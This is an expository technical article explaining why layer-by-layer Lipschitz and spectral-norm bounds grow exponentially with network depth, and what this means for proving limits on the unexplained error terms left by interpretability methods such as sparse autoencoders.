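# Why layer-by-layer Lipschitz and norm bounds grow exponentially with network depth

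## Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and the unexplained part of a network

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Engineers use these bounds to certify that a small change to an image cannot change how a neural network classifies it, and theorists use them to explain why trained networks work on data they have not seen. The usual way to bound a deep network is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds together. The result is a valid bound, but it usually grows exponentially with the number of layers and can exceed any observed change by many orders of magnitude.

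That gap matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. So far, its explanations of language models have left a little of what each layer does unexplained. A guarantee about the whole network therefore requires a bound on how much these unexplained parts can change the output.

### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another by passing it through a series of layers. The simplest layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors passed between layers are called activations.

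Many deep networks also have residual connections, where a layer computes $x + \varphi(x)$, adding a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are built this way. They keep one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and alternate ordinary matrix-and-nonlinearity blocks with attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from the tokens available to it, with weights that also depend on the vectors.

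### How far a matrix stretches a vector

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of $A$, which are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written $\|A\|_2$. Here it is 3, so $A$ makes no vector more than three times as long.

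The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{4+1+1+4} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, $\sqrt{9+1}$, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger. For example, the 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 31.6.

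If an activation has an error of length 0.1, the error has length at most 0.3 after the activation passes through $A$. If the error points along (1, −1), its length stays 0.1. If its direction is random, its root-mean-square length becomes about 0.22, because the root-mean-square stretch of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix over random directions is its Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

### Lipschitz constants and local sensitivity

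A layer with a nonlinearity has no single matrix to measure, so the definition has to compare pairs of inputs. A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2 \le K\,\|u - v\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over its whole domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys these constants for common building blocks. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm. For ReLU it is 1, since ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. For GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that many transformers use, it is about 1.13.

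So the layer $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 3. The constant is exactly 3, because the layer maps (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (3, 3) and (6, 6), which are three times as far apart.

The same layer is much less sensitive at other inputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, describes how the function responds to very small changes around one point. Its spectral norm at that point is the local sensitivity.

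| Input | $Ax$ | What ReLU does | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | keeps both entries | 3 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | zeroes the second | $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | zeroes both | 0 |

Near (−1, −1), a small error disappears. The Lipschitz constant is still 3, because it must hold for every input. On the domains considered here, it equals the largest local sensitivity (using a generalized derivative at the kinks of ReLU). Real data need not come near the inputs where the sensitivity is largest.

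Luo and colleagues show that a residual connection adds at most 1 to the Lipschitz constant, so $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$ has a constant of at most 4. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Each score that sets the averaging weights is a product of two vectors, so multiplying every token's vector by 10 multiplies the scores by 100. The average then switches abruptly between tokens, and a tiny change near the switching point can replace one token's vector with another's. If the inputs stay inside a ball of fixed radius, the constant is finite, and one bound in the survey grows roughly with the square of that radius and the square root of the number of tokens. Any Lipschitz bound for a transformer therefore first requires a limit on the size of its activations.

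### What an explanation leaves out

Interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that they can study one at a time. Whatever parts they choose, they can always write

$$\text{network} = \text{explained part} + \text{unexplained term},$$

where the unexplained term is simply the difference between what the network computes and what the explanation accounts for.

For activations, the most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can name. If $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ the rebuilt version, then

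$$h = \hat h + e(h),$$

and $e(h)$ is the unexplained term. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces how such directions affect one another, keeps the error in its diagrams as a component in its own right. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later method that does the same at every layer and token position. On a given prompt, the resulting replacement model matches the original exactly, because the error terms absorb whatever the dictionary missed. The match is bookkeeping, and it would hold just as well if the explanation were terrible.

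*Sparse Feature Circuits* put the error at 1–15% of the activations' variance, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Lipschitz bounds use unsquared distances, so we take the square root, which gives an error of roughly 10–39% of the typical distance from the mean.

The percentage can also mislead because it is measured against total variance, which a single direction can dominate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well scores highly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. On the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the total-variance figure understated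 the error there by a factor of about 890. Across the models they tested, standard autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The same split works for weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break each weight matrix $W$ of a small language model into a sum of very simple matrices, each built from just two vectors, plus a remainder:

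$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

The matrix $A$ from above shows what this looks like:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right adds the two inputs and multiplies the sum by 1.5. Suppose that is the whole explanation, so the other matrix is $\Delta$. For the input (1, 0.9), the true output is (2.9, 2.8) and $\Delta$ contributes (0.05, −0.05), under 2% of the output's length. For the input (1, −1), the explained part gives zero and $\Delta$ produces the entire output. The explanation would therefore look accurate to a researcher whose data all resembled (1, 0.9).

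For a given input $x$, an error $\Delta$ in the weights produces an error $\Delta x$ in the activations, whose length is at most $\|\Delta\|_2\,\|x\|_2$. From there on, the two kinds of remainder pose the same problem.

In the real model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues trained $\Delta$ to be small and unimportant. Dropping it and keeping everything else raised the model's prediction loss on held-out text only from 2.71 to 2.72. But the original model had reached a loss of 2.72 after about 82% of its training computation, so by that measure dropping $\Delta$ cancels the gain from roughly the last 18%.

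### Guarantees, estimates and vacuous bounds

One ambition for interpretability is to list every feature of a model and check whether each one is safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds this plan in two earlier works, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. If the list is incomplete, every item could pass inspection and the model could still misbehave through something the list omits. A low average error is weak evidence against this, because a behavior that appears on one input in a million adds almost nothing to an average over ordinary text, however harmful it is.

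Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that opaque systems are not used in many safety-critical and financial settings because their makers cannot fully set limits on their behavior and a few mistakes could do great harm. Interpretability might help, but *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, lists the error built into the best current tools as one reason to doubt that it can support very confident conclusions. A proved limit on the effect of the unexplained term would solve this problem, but most current methods don't provide one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that for transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins for a transformer's matrix-and-nonlinearity blocks, no bound on the approximation error carries over into the explanations built on them.

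A limit of this kind is a worst-case bound, meaning it holds for every possible input or error, however unlikely. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which builds proofs on interpretations, describes the idea as "pessimal ablation". Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it does not cover. To prove a bound, one in effect sets those parts to whatever values hurt performance most. A typical-case estimate may describe the usual effect of an error very accurately, but it does not guarantee a limit.

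The worst-case stretch and the root-mean-square stretch over random directions are close for the two-dimensional matrix $A$, at 3 and 2.24. The gap can be much wider for larger matrices. If a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1, its worst-case stretch is 10, but its root-mean-square stretch is about 1.05. An error is stretched by the full factor of 10 only if it lines up with one particular direction out of a thousand.

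The worst case can also matter in practice. For each input, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues marks some pieces of the weights as unimportant, and in principle it should be possible to remove these in any combination. Removing random amounts of them raised the loss moderately, to 2.84. The team then searched for the most damaging combination and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, and the random trials gave little hint of the larger number. The team adds that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, so the larger number may be an unfair test. The search also shows only that the worst case is at least this bad, and a guarantee would require a proof that nothing worse exists.

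Such a proof can succeed and still be useless. Suppose a network picks the larger of two output scores, which differ by 0.5. If the unexplained term can move the output by at most 0.3, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most $0.3 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$, so the choice cannot change. If the best provable limit is 0.9, the gap could shrink by 1.27, and the proof doesn't establish which score wins, even if the true error is 0.01. A bound that is true but rules nothing out, such as an error rate of at most 300% or an accuracy of at least 0%, is called vacuous. Gross and colleagues ran into vacuous accuracy bounds, and they suggest that typical-case guarantees might be a way around them.

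Most of the measurements above cover a single layer or a four-layer model. Large language models have dozens of layers. Each layer can add its own unexplained term, and every later layer then acts on the errors it receives. Does a small unexplained term in every layer have only a small effect on the output?

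## How multiplying layer constants makes an error bound grow

A guarantee about the output has to limit how much a whole chain of layers can stretch an error. The limit comes from a short argument. Suppose $f$ is $K_f$-Lipschitz and $g$ is $K_g$-Lipschitz. Then for any inputs $u$ and $v$,

$$\|g(f(u)) - g(f(v))\|_2 \le K_g\,\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2 \le K_g K_f\,\|u - v\|_2 .$$

Applying $f$ and then $g$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_g K_f$. This is the composition rule, and using it once per layer gives the product bound. For a network that alternates weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ with ReLUs, which have a constant of 1, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, write it as

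$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_L\|_2 .$$

If every matrix in a 24-layer network has spectral norm 1.5, the product bound is $1.5^{24}$, or about 16,800. Doubling the depth squares the bound, to about 283 million. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, noted that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth, and designed a training method that prevents this by keeping every layer's constant at or below 1.

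### Fresh errors at every layer

The product bound deals with an error that is already there in the input. With an explanation, new errors also arrive at every layer.

Let $g_k$ be the real layer $k$ and $\hat g_k$ its explained version. Run both networks on the same input, and call their activations after layer $k$ $x_k$ and $\hat x_k$. The difference between them splits into two parts:

$$\hat x_k - x_k = \big[g_k(\hat x_{k-1}) - g_k(x_{k-1})\big] + \big[\hat g_k(\hat x_{k-1}) - g_k(\hat x_{k-1})\big].$$

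The left bracket is the old error after a trip through the real layer. The right bracket compares the two versions of the layer on the same input, so it is the fresh error. Write $r_k$ for the length of the total error, $c_k$ for the layer's Lipschitz constant and $d_k$ for the largest possible fresh error. Then

$$r_k \le c_k\, r_{k-1} + d_k, \qquad r_0 = 0 .$$

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives this recursion for a pipeline of fitted stages and unrolls it into a sum in which each fresh error picks up the constants of all the layers after it:

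$$r_L \le \sum_{k=1}^{L} d_k \prod_{j>k} c_j .$$

If every layer has the same constant $c$ and the same fresh error $d$, the sum is a geometric series:

$$r_L \le d\,(1 + c + \dots + c^{L-1}) = d\,\frac{c^L - 1}{c - 1},$$

or simply $dL$ when $c = 1$. *Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (2025) reaches the same formula for chains of learned reasoning steps. With $d = 0.01$, the bound on the final error is:

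| Layer constant $c$ | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 337 | 5.7 million |

When $c < 1$, the total never exceeds $d/(1-c)$, which is 0.1 here, however deep the network is. But constants below 1 also shrink the differences between inputs. At $c = 0.9$, two inputs that start a distance of 1 apart end up at most 0.08 apart after 24 layers.

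Above $c = 1$, the early layers contribute most of the bound. In the 24-layer case with $c = 1.5$, the fresh error from the first layer accounts for a third of the 337, and the first six layers together account for 91%. More accurate explanations help little. Halving $d$ halves the bound, but adding two layers more than undoes the gain. Every layer's fresh error would have to be below 0.00001 to bring the 24-layer bound down to 0.3. The bound avoids this growth only if every $d_k$ is zero, in which case, as *Exactness at Inference* points out, it is zero whatever the constants are.

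To measure $d_k$, the split above compares the two versions of a layer on $\hat x_{k-1}$, an activation from the explained network, but researchers normally measure an explanation's error on activations from the real network. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), which applies the recursion to text classifiers whose predictions vary with the serving context, shows the other way to split the error. This split inserts $\hat g_k(x_{k-1})$ instead, so it compares the two versions on real activations, but $c_k$ then has to be the constant of the explained layer. With either split, $d_k$ is a maximum over every activation that can occur.

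### When the unexplained part is in the weights

If the explanation leaves out part of a weight matrix, the new error also depends on the size of the activations. A lemma in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) covers this case. The paper uses the lemma as a step toward predicting test error, but it applies to any change in the weights.

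Take a ReLU network with $L$ weight matrices $W_i$ and no added constants, and inputs of length at most $B$. Remove an unexplained part $\Delta_i$ from each matrix. If

$$\|\Delta_i\|_2 \le \frac{1}{L}\,\|W_i\|_2 \quad \text{for every layer } i,$$

then the output changes by at most

$$e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|\Delta_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}, \qquad e \approx 2.718 .$$

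The proof uses the recursion again. At layer $i$, the matrix $W_i - \Delta_i$ acts on an activation that is already off by $r_{i-1}$, and dropping $\Delta_i$ adds a fresh error of at most $\|\Delta_i\|_2$ times the length of the real activation:

$$r_i \le \big(\|W_i\|_2 + \|\Delta_i\|_2\big)\,r_{i-1} + \|\Delta_i\|_2\, B\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

The last product appears because ReLU never lengthens a vector, so the earlier layers can increase the real activation's norm by at most the product of their matrix norms. The lemma's condition caps the factor in front of $r_{i-1}$ at $(1 + 1/L)\|W_i\|_2$. Over $L$ layers, the extra factors of $1 + 1/L$ multiply to less than $e$. Each $\Delta_i$ contributes one term in which its norm replaces that of $W_i$ in the full product, and factoring out that product leaves the sum of ratios.

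Every layer now counts equally, whereas in the table early layers counted for more. An error in an early layer passes through more matrices, but an error in a late layer starts from an activation with a larger bound, and the two effects balance exactly.

Suppose all 24 matrices have spectral norm 1.5 and the explanation misses 1% of each, measured by spectral norm. The lemma's condition holds because 1% is less than 1/24, or about 4%. The lemma then limits the output change to about 11,000 times $B$, which is 65% of $16{,}834B$, the largest output the norms allow. Solving the recursion exactly, without rounding up to $e$, lowers the 65% to 27%. The bound is therefore not bad relative to the largest possible output, but a network's real outputs may be thousands of times smaller, and then the bound is vacuous.

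The condition is also strict. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the matrix $A$ had spectral norm 3 and its unexplained part had spectral norm 1. Because the ratio is 1/3, the lemma covers networks of such layers only up to depth three, even though the unexplained part contributed under 2% of the output on the input (1, 0.9).

Measuring each layer's error directly avoids the need to bound the activations, leaving norms only for the layers after it. *BALF* (2025), which compresses networks by replacing weight matrices with simpler ones, bounds its output error this way. The paper still describes the bound as informative rather than practical in deep networks, mainly because of the products of spectral norms.

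### Residual connections

If $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $a$, the residual block $x + \varphi(x)$ contributes a factor of $1 + a$ to the product bound, which is above 1 for any $a > 0$. The factor of 1.5 in the table could come from blocks with $a = 0.5$, even though $\varphi$ itself shrinks any error to at most half its size.

Sometimes the actual growth matches the bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the example of a block that copies its input. The block's constant is 1, but the residual connection adds the input to the output, giving $x + x = 2x$, so every layer doubles every vector. Transformers usually have two residual blocks per layer, one for attention and one for the feedforward network, so the bound for a 24-layer transformer has 48 factors. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle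 for Post-Training Quantization*, finds the same pattern in transformers whose weights have been rounded to save memory. The bound multiplies an early rounding error by $1 + K_m$ for each later block $m$.

At each block, an error can take the skip connection or go through $\varphi$, so there are $2^L$ paths through the network. Luo and colleagues prove that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum, over all paths, of the product of the constants along each path. With 24 blocks and $a = 0.5$, there are about 16.8 million paths, and none of them lengthens an error. A path that goes through $\varphi$ in exactly eight blocks shrinks the error to at most 0.4% of its size, but there are 735,471 such paths, and together they add 2,873 to the bound. The total reaches 16,834 because the bound adds the lengths of all these small contributions as though they pointed in the same direction.

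The product stays bounded if deeper networks have proportionally weaker corrections. With $a = 1/L$, the product is $(1 + 1/L)^L$, which stays below $e$ at any depth. For 24 blocks and fresh errors of 0.01, the bound on the final error is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for $c = 1$. More generally, $a = k/L$ keeps the product below $e^k$ at any depth, but $k$ has to be modest, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

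Newhouse and colleagues tried to build this into a transformer by replacing $x + \varphi(x)$ with

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\varphi(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If $\varphi$ has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole block. In a transformer with 145 million parameters, keeping the weight norms (in a rescaled version of the spectral norm) at 1 gave a Lipschitz bound of 10. But the model then predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline they had to allow norms of up to 16, and the bound rose to $10^{264}$. With norms that large, two matrices in a row can stretch a vector 256 times, and a weight of $1/N$ doesn't compensate for that. The largest activation entry the team saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which they take as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. The size of an activation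 is not the same thing as its sensitivity, though, so this is only indirect evidence.

### Attention

Kim and colleagues prove that unrestricted attention has no finite Lipschitz constant by considering a token whose vector is zero. In a simple example, three tokens have the single numbers 0, $r$ and $-r$ as their vectors, and the score between two tokens is their product. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it averages all three equally and outputs 0. If it moves slightly, its scores with $r$ and $-r$ shift in opposite directions, and its output changes at a rate of $(1 + 2r^2)/3$, which is 67 for $r = 10$ and about 6,700 for $r = 100$. In general, the rate grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit.

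For bounded inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for $n$ tokens with vectors of length at most $R$, the constant of a single attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4\,(4n+1) + n}\,,$$

where $A$ is the matrix that produces the scores and $V$ the one that transforms the vectors before averaging. Suppose both have spectral norm 1. Then 1,000 tokens of length at most 1 give a constant of about 122, and raising the maximum length to 10 gives about 11,000. Even with the smaller figure, 24 residual attention blocks have a product bound of about $10^{50}$.

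$R$ is usually known because normalization layers rescale the vectors before they reach attention. Castin and colleagues note that $R$ then depends only on the network's weights. In a network without normalization layers, as in the experiments of Newhouse and colleagues, one must first bound the activations layer by layer. For the error recursion, $R$ must bound the activations of both the explained network and the real one.

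Castin and colleagues show that some inputs reach the $\sqrt{n}$ growth at the lengths used in practice, so it is not an artifact of the proof. Other inputs do not cause this growth. For example, when $V$ is the identity, a sequence of identical tokens has a local sensitivity of exactly 1. On real text, the researchers found that the sensitivity of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 grew more like $n^{1/4}$.

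Much of the difference comes from how attention distributes its weight across tokens. The weights are most sensitive when two tokens each receive half the weight, and hardly change when one token receives nearly all of it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses this to bound local sensitivity, and reports that the bound is tighter than earlier ones across every head and layer of a large image transformer on 5,000 images. However, the bound applies at a single input, so using it for an error of a given size would require showing that it holds at every point the error could reach.

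### Where the slack enters

The product bound is exact only if every error leaves a layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls this a very pessimistic assumption and corrects for it with factors of at most 1 that measure how well consecutive layers line up. In high dimensions the correction can be large. For example, two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices that each have one singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1 have a product bound of 100. If the first matrix sends its most-stretched vector in a direction unrelated to the one the second matrix stretches most, those two directions are almost perpendicular, and the matrices together stretch no vector by more than a factor of about 12.

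ReLUs add slack of another kind, because they switch off. Consider the tiny network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x| .$$

Its two weight matrices are $(1, -1)^\top$ and $(1, 1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt 2$, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1, since the two ReLUs are never active at the same time. Replacing each ReLU with the absolute value function, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, makes the network compute $2|x|$, and the product bound is then exact. Syed and Hu (2025) explain in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the product bound holds for any activation function with constant 1 and does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

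The recursion also adds the lengths of old and fresh errors, which is right only if they point the same way. Twenty-four errors of length 0.01 in perpendicular directions have a combined length of 0.05, compared with 0.24 when they line up. Errors can also cancel. If $r$ is the old error and $s$ is everything that a residual block adds to it, then

$$\|r + s\|_2^2 = \|r\|_2^2 + \|s\|_2^2 + 2\langle r, s\rangle ,$$

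and the last term is negative when $s$ points against $r$. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured this term in the 64-layer language model Qwen3-32B after rounding its weights to four bits. Over the first 48 layers it offset 50.2% of the growth that the added errors would otherwise have caused. In a randomly initialized copy it was close to zero, so the model acquires the cancellation during training. When the team removed it from the middle layers while keeping each added error the same size, the relative error at the end was 2.94 times as large. Nobody has shown that the unexplained terms of an interpretability method cancel in the same way, and a guarantee couldn't rely on it without a proof.

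### Two networks with the same layer norms

It is tempting to look for a cleverer formula that takes the same layer norms and gives a smaller answer. No such formula exists, and two small networks are enough to show why. Let

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and build a network from 20 layers that alternate $P$ and $Q$, with ReLUs in between. Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. But $Q$ exactly undoes $P$. Whatever one layer doubles, the next one halves, and the network as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The error recursion does no better. With fresh errors of 0.01 in every layer it gives a limit of about 10,486, and the largest error that can actually occur is 0.3.

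If all 20 layers use $P$, each layer doubles the first coordinate. The ReLUs don't change positive numbers, so the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) end up $2^{20}$ apart, and the product bound is exact. The recursion is also exact when the new error at every layer points along the positive first coordinate, which makes the final error about 10,486.

The two networks have the same singular values in every layer, and so the same spectral and Frobenius norms. Any bound computed from these numbers alone must be the same for both networks, and it must be at least $2^{20}$ to be valid for the aligned one. The same construction works for any list of spectral norms, because putting each norm in the top-left corner of a diagonal matrix makes the product bound exact.

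A tighter bound therefore has to use the matrices themselves and how they combine. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Syed and Hu describe LipSDP as the least conservative compromise available in polynomial time. It solves one large optimization problem over all the layers, using the limits on the activation's slope, and gives the correct answer of 1 for both the alternating network and the $|x|$ network. ECLipsE-Fast, a quicker method that works through the layers in order, gives 1.41 for $|x|$, and the variants that Syed and Hu propose can get arbitrarily close to 1.

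These methods are hard to use on language models. LipSDP works poorly on networks that are both deep and wide, and Syed and Hu describe scaling it to very large ones as an open research question. The version they present also covers only plain feedforward networks whose activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes attention and the GELU activation, whose slope reaches 1.13. They write that the product of spectral norms is arguably still the most popular bound for large networks.

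## What is proved about networks built for the worst case and networks with random weights

The two artificial 20-layer networks at the end of the previous section had the same layer norms, but their Lipschitz constants were 1 and about a million. Recent proofs cover networks closer to the ones people train. With a common kind of normalization, the true Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. In very wide ReLU networks with random weights, it barely grows.

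### Growth that weight norms miss

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values so that they have a fixed overall size across a batch, a group of inputs that the network processes together. It is common in image classifiers because it makes deep networks easier to train. Write the batch as a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each layer multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix and then scales every column to length 1:

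$$X^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{BN}\big(X^{(\ell-1)} W_\ell\big), \qquad \mathrm{BN}(X)_{ij} = \frac{X_{ij}}{\|X_{:j}\|_2}.$$

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies this network with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve a vector's length, so the product of their spectral norms is 1 at any depth. The paper proves that for every depth $m$, some choice of these matrices gives the network a true Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{\gamma m}$, where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive and do not depend on $m$.

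Two neurons per layer are enough to see how this happens. Let every layer rotate by 30 degrees, which replaces the columns $a$ and $b$ with

$$0.866\,a + 0.5\,b \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.5\,a + 0.866\,b .$$

If the two columns are identical, the new ones are $1.366a$ and $0.366a$, and normalization turns both back into $a$. The batch passes through every layer unchanged. Now suppose there is a small angle $\theta$ between the columns. The rotation again makes one column long and the other short, and normalization stretches the short one by a factor of about 2.7. Working out the new angle $\theta'$ gives

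$$\tan\theta' = 2\tan\theta ,$$

so a small angle doubles at every layer. An angle of a millionth of a radian grows to about 46 degrees after 20 layers. The two batches start $10^{-6}$ apart and end at least 0.55 apart, which means the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 550,000.

A matrix with identical columns is an example of a rank-deficient matrix, one whose columns are linearly dependent. The general proof also compares a rank-deficient batch with a close neighbor. For batches with $k$ columns, it uses the score

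$$I(X) = \frac{\det(X^\top X)^{1/k}}{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)/k},$$

which is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and equally long, and 0 when the matrix is rank-deficient. A random rotation followed by normalization raises this score on average, by at least a fixed factor until it gets close to 1. Some rotation must do at least as well as the average, so the proof picks one such rotation for each layer. A batch can therefore start exponentially close to rank-deficient and still end with nearly perpendicular columns. Its rank-deficient neighbor can't follow, because multiplying by a matrix and rescaling columns never makes dependent columns independent. The outputs end up a fixed distance apart, and dividing that by the exponentially small starting distance gives the result.

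Weight norms don't reflect this stretching because it happens in the normalization. A product bound with an extra factor for each normalization layer would account for it, but that factor may be infinite. A column close to zero can reverse direction after a tiny change, so the formula above has no finite Lipschitz constant even for one layer. Practical versions avoid this by adding a small number to the squared length before dividing. In the two-neuron example, no column is shorter than 0.36 before rescaling, so the growth comes from 20 moderate steps rather than from columns close to zero.

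ReLUs do not prevent the growth either. Soleymani and colleagues add 2 to every normalized value, which keeps all the ReLUs active, so the same proof still works. They also show that a linear classifier on top of the network can have a comfortable margin on one input and still change its prediction after an exponentially small perturbation.

Errors in the weights can grow in the same way. The team fixes the input, moves the difference between the two batches into the first weight matrix, and leaves the later layers unchanged. An exponentially small change to one matrix then changes the output by a fixed amount. An explanation that missed a piece of that size could account for almost all of the matrix and still get the output wrong. The lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues from the previous section rules this out in a ReLU network with spectral norms of 1 and no normalization or biases.

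Language models usually normalize each token's vector separately, so the batch construction does not apply to them directly. But similar growth is possible there too. RMSNorm, one of the usual choices, rescales each vector to a fixed length. Suppose every layer first multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has spectral norm 1. If $\delta$ is small, the vector $(1, \delta)$ becomes $(0.5, \delta)$, and rescaling turns it into roughly $(1, 2\delta)$. The vector $(1, 0)$ always comes back as $(1, 0)$. Each layer therefore doubles the small difference between them.

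### How often the growth appears

These are worst cases, and random errors seem not to produce them. In numerical tests with two neurons per layer, Soleymani and colleagues found exponential growth for their constructed pair of inputs and for rotated copies of it. For inputs that differed by random Gaussian noise, the growth was nearly flat with depth at the median and the 95th percentile.

The team also looked for the effect in image classifiers. An image is a matrix of pixel values, and ordinary images are close to low-rank. Independent noise on every pixel adds directions that the original image lacks, while noise that changes only the image's singular values only strengthens or weakens its existing patterns. If the theory carries over, a batch-normalized network should be much more robust to the second kind.

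The researchers tested this on a pretrained ResNet56 with CIFAR-10 images and on small networks with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared noise applied independently to pixels, rows, columns or singular values, at the same total strength. Singular-value noise did much less damage to accuracy, confidence and classification margins. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that normalization is the cause, because pixel noise also adds fine texture that ordinary images lack, and a network without normalization might be just as sensitive to it.

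### The case that normalization reduces sensitivity

A year earlier, Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, had argued that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially. The argument adds one factor per normalization layer to the product bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{k}\|W_k\|_2 \;\prod_k \mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{norm}_k).$$

For batch normalization, Than uses each neuron's standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole data distribution instead of over the current batch. Normalization then divides by a fixed number, which shrinks errors if $\sigma$ is above 1. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the product of the weight norms was about $10^{50}$, and the 20 normalization layers contributed a factor of about $10^{-25}$. Taken at face value, these figures still give a bound of about $10^{25}$, which is too large to be useful.

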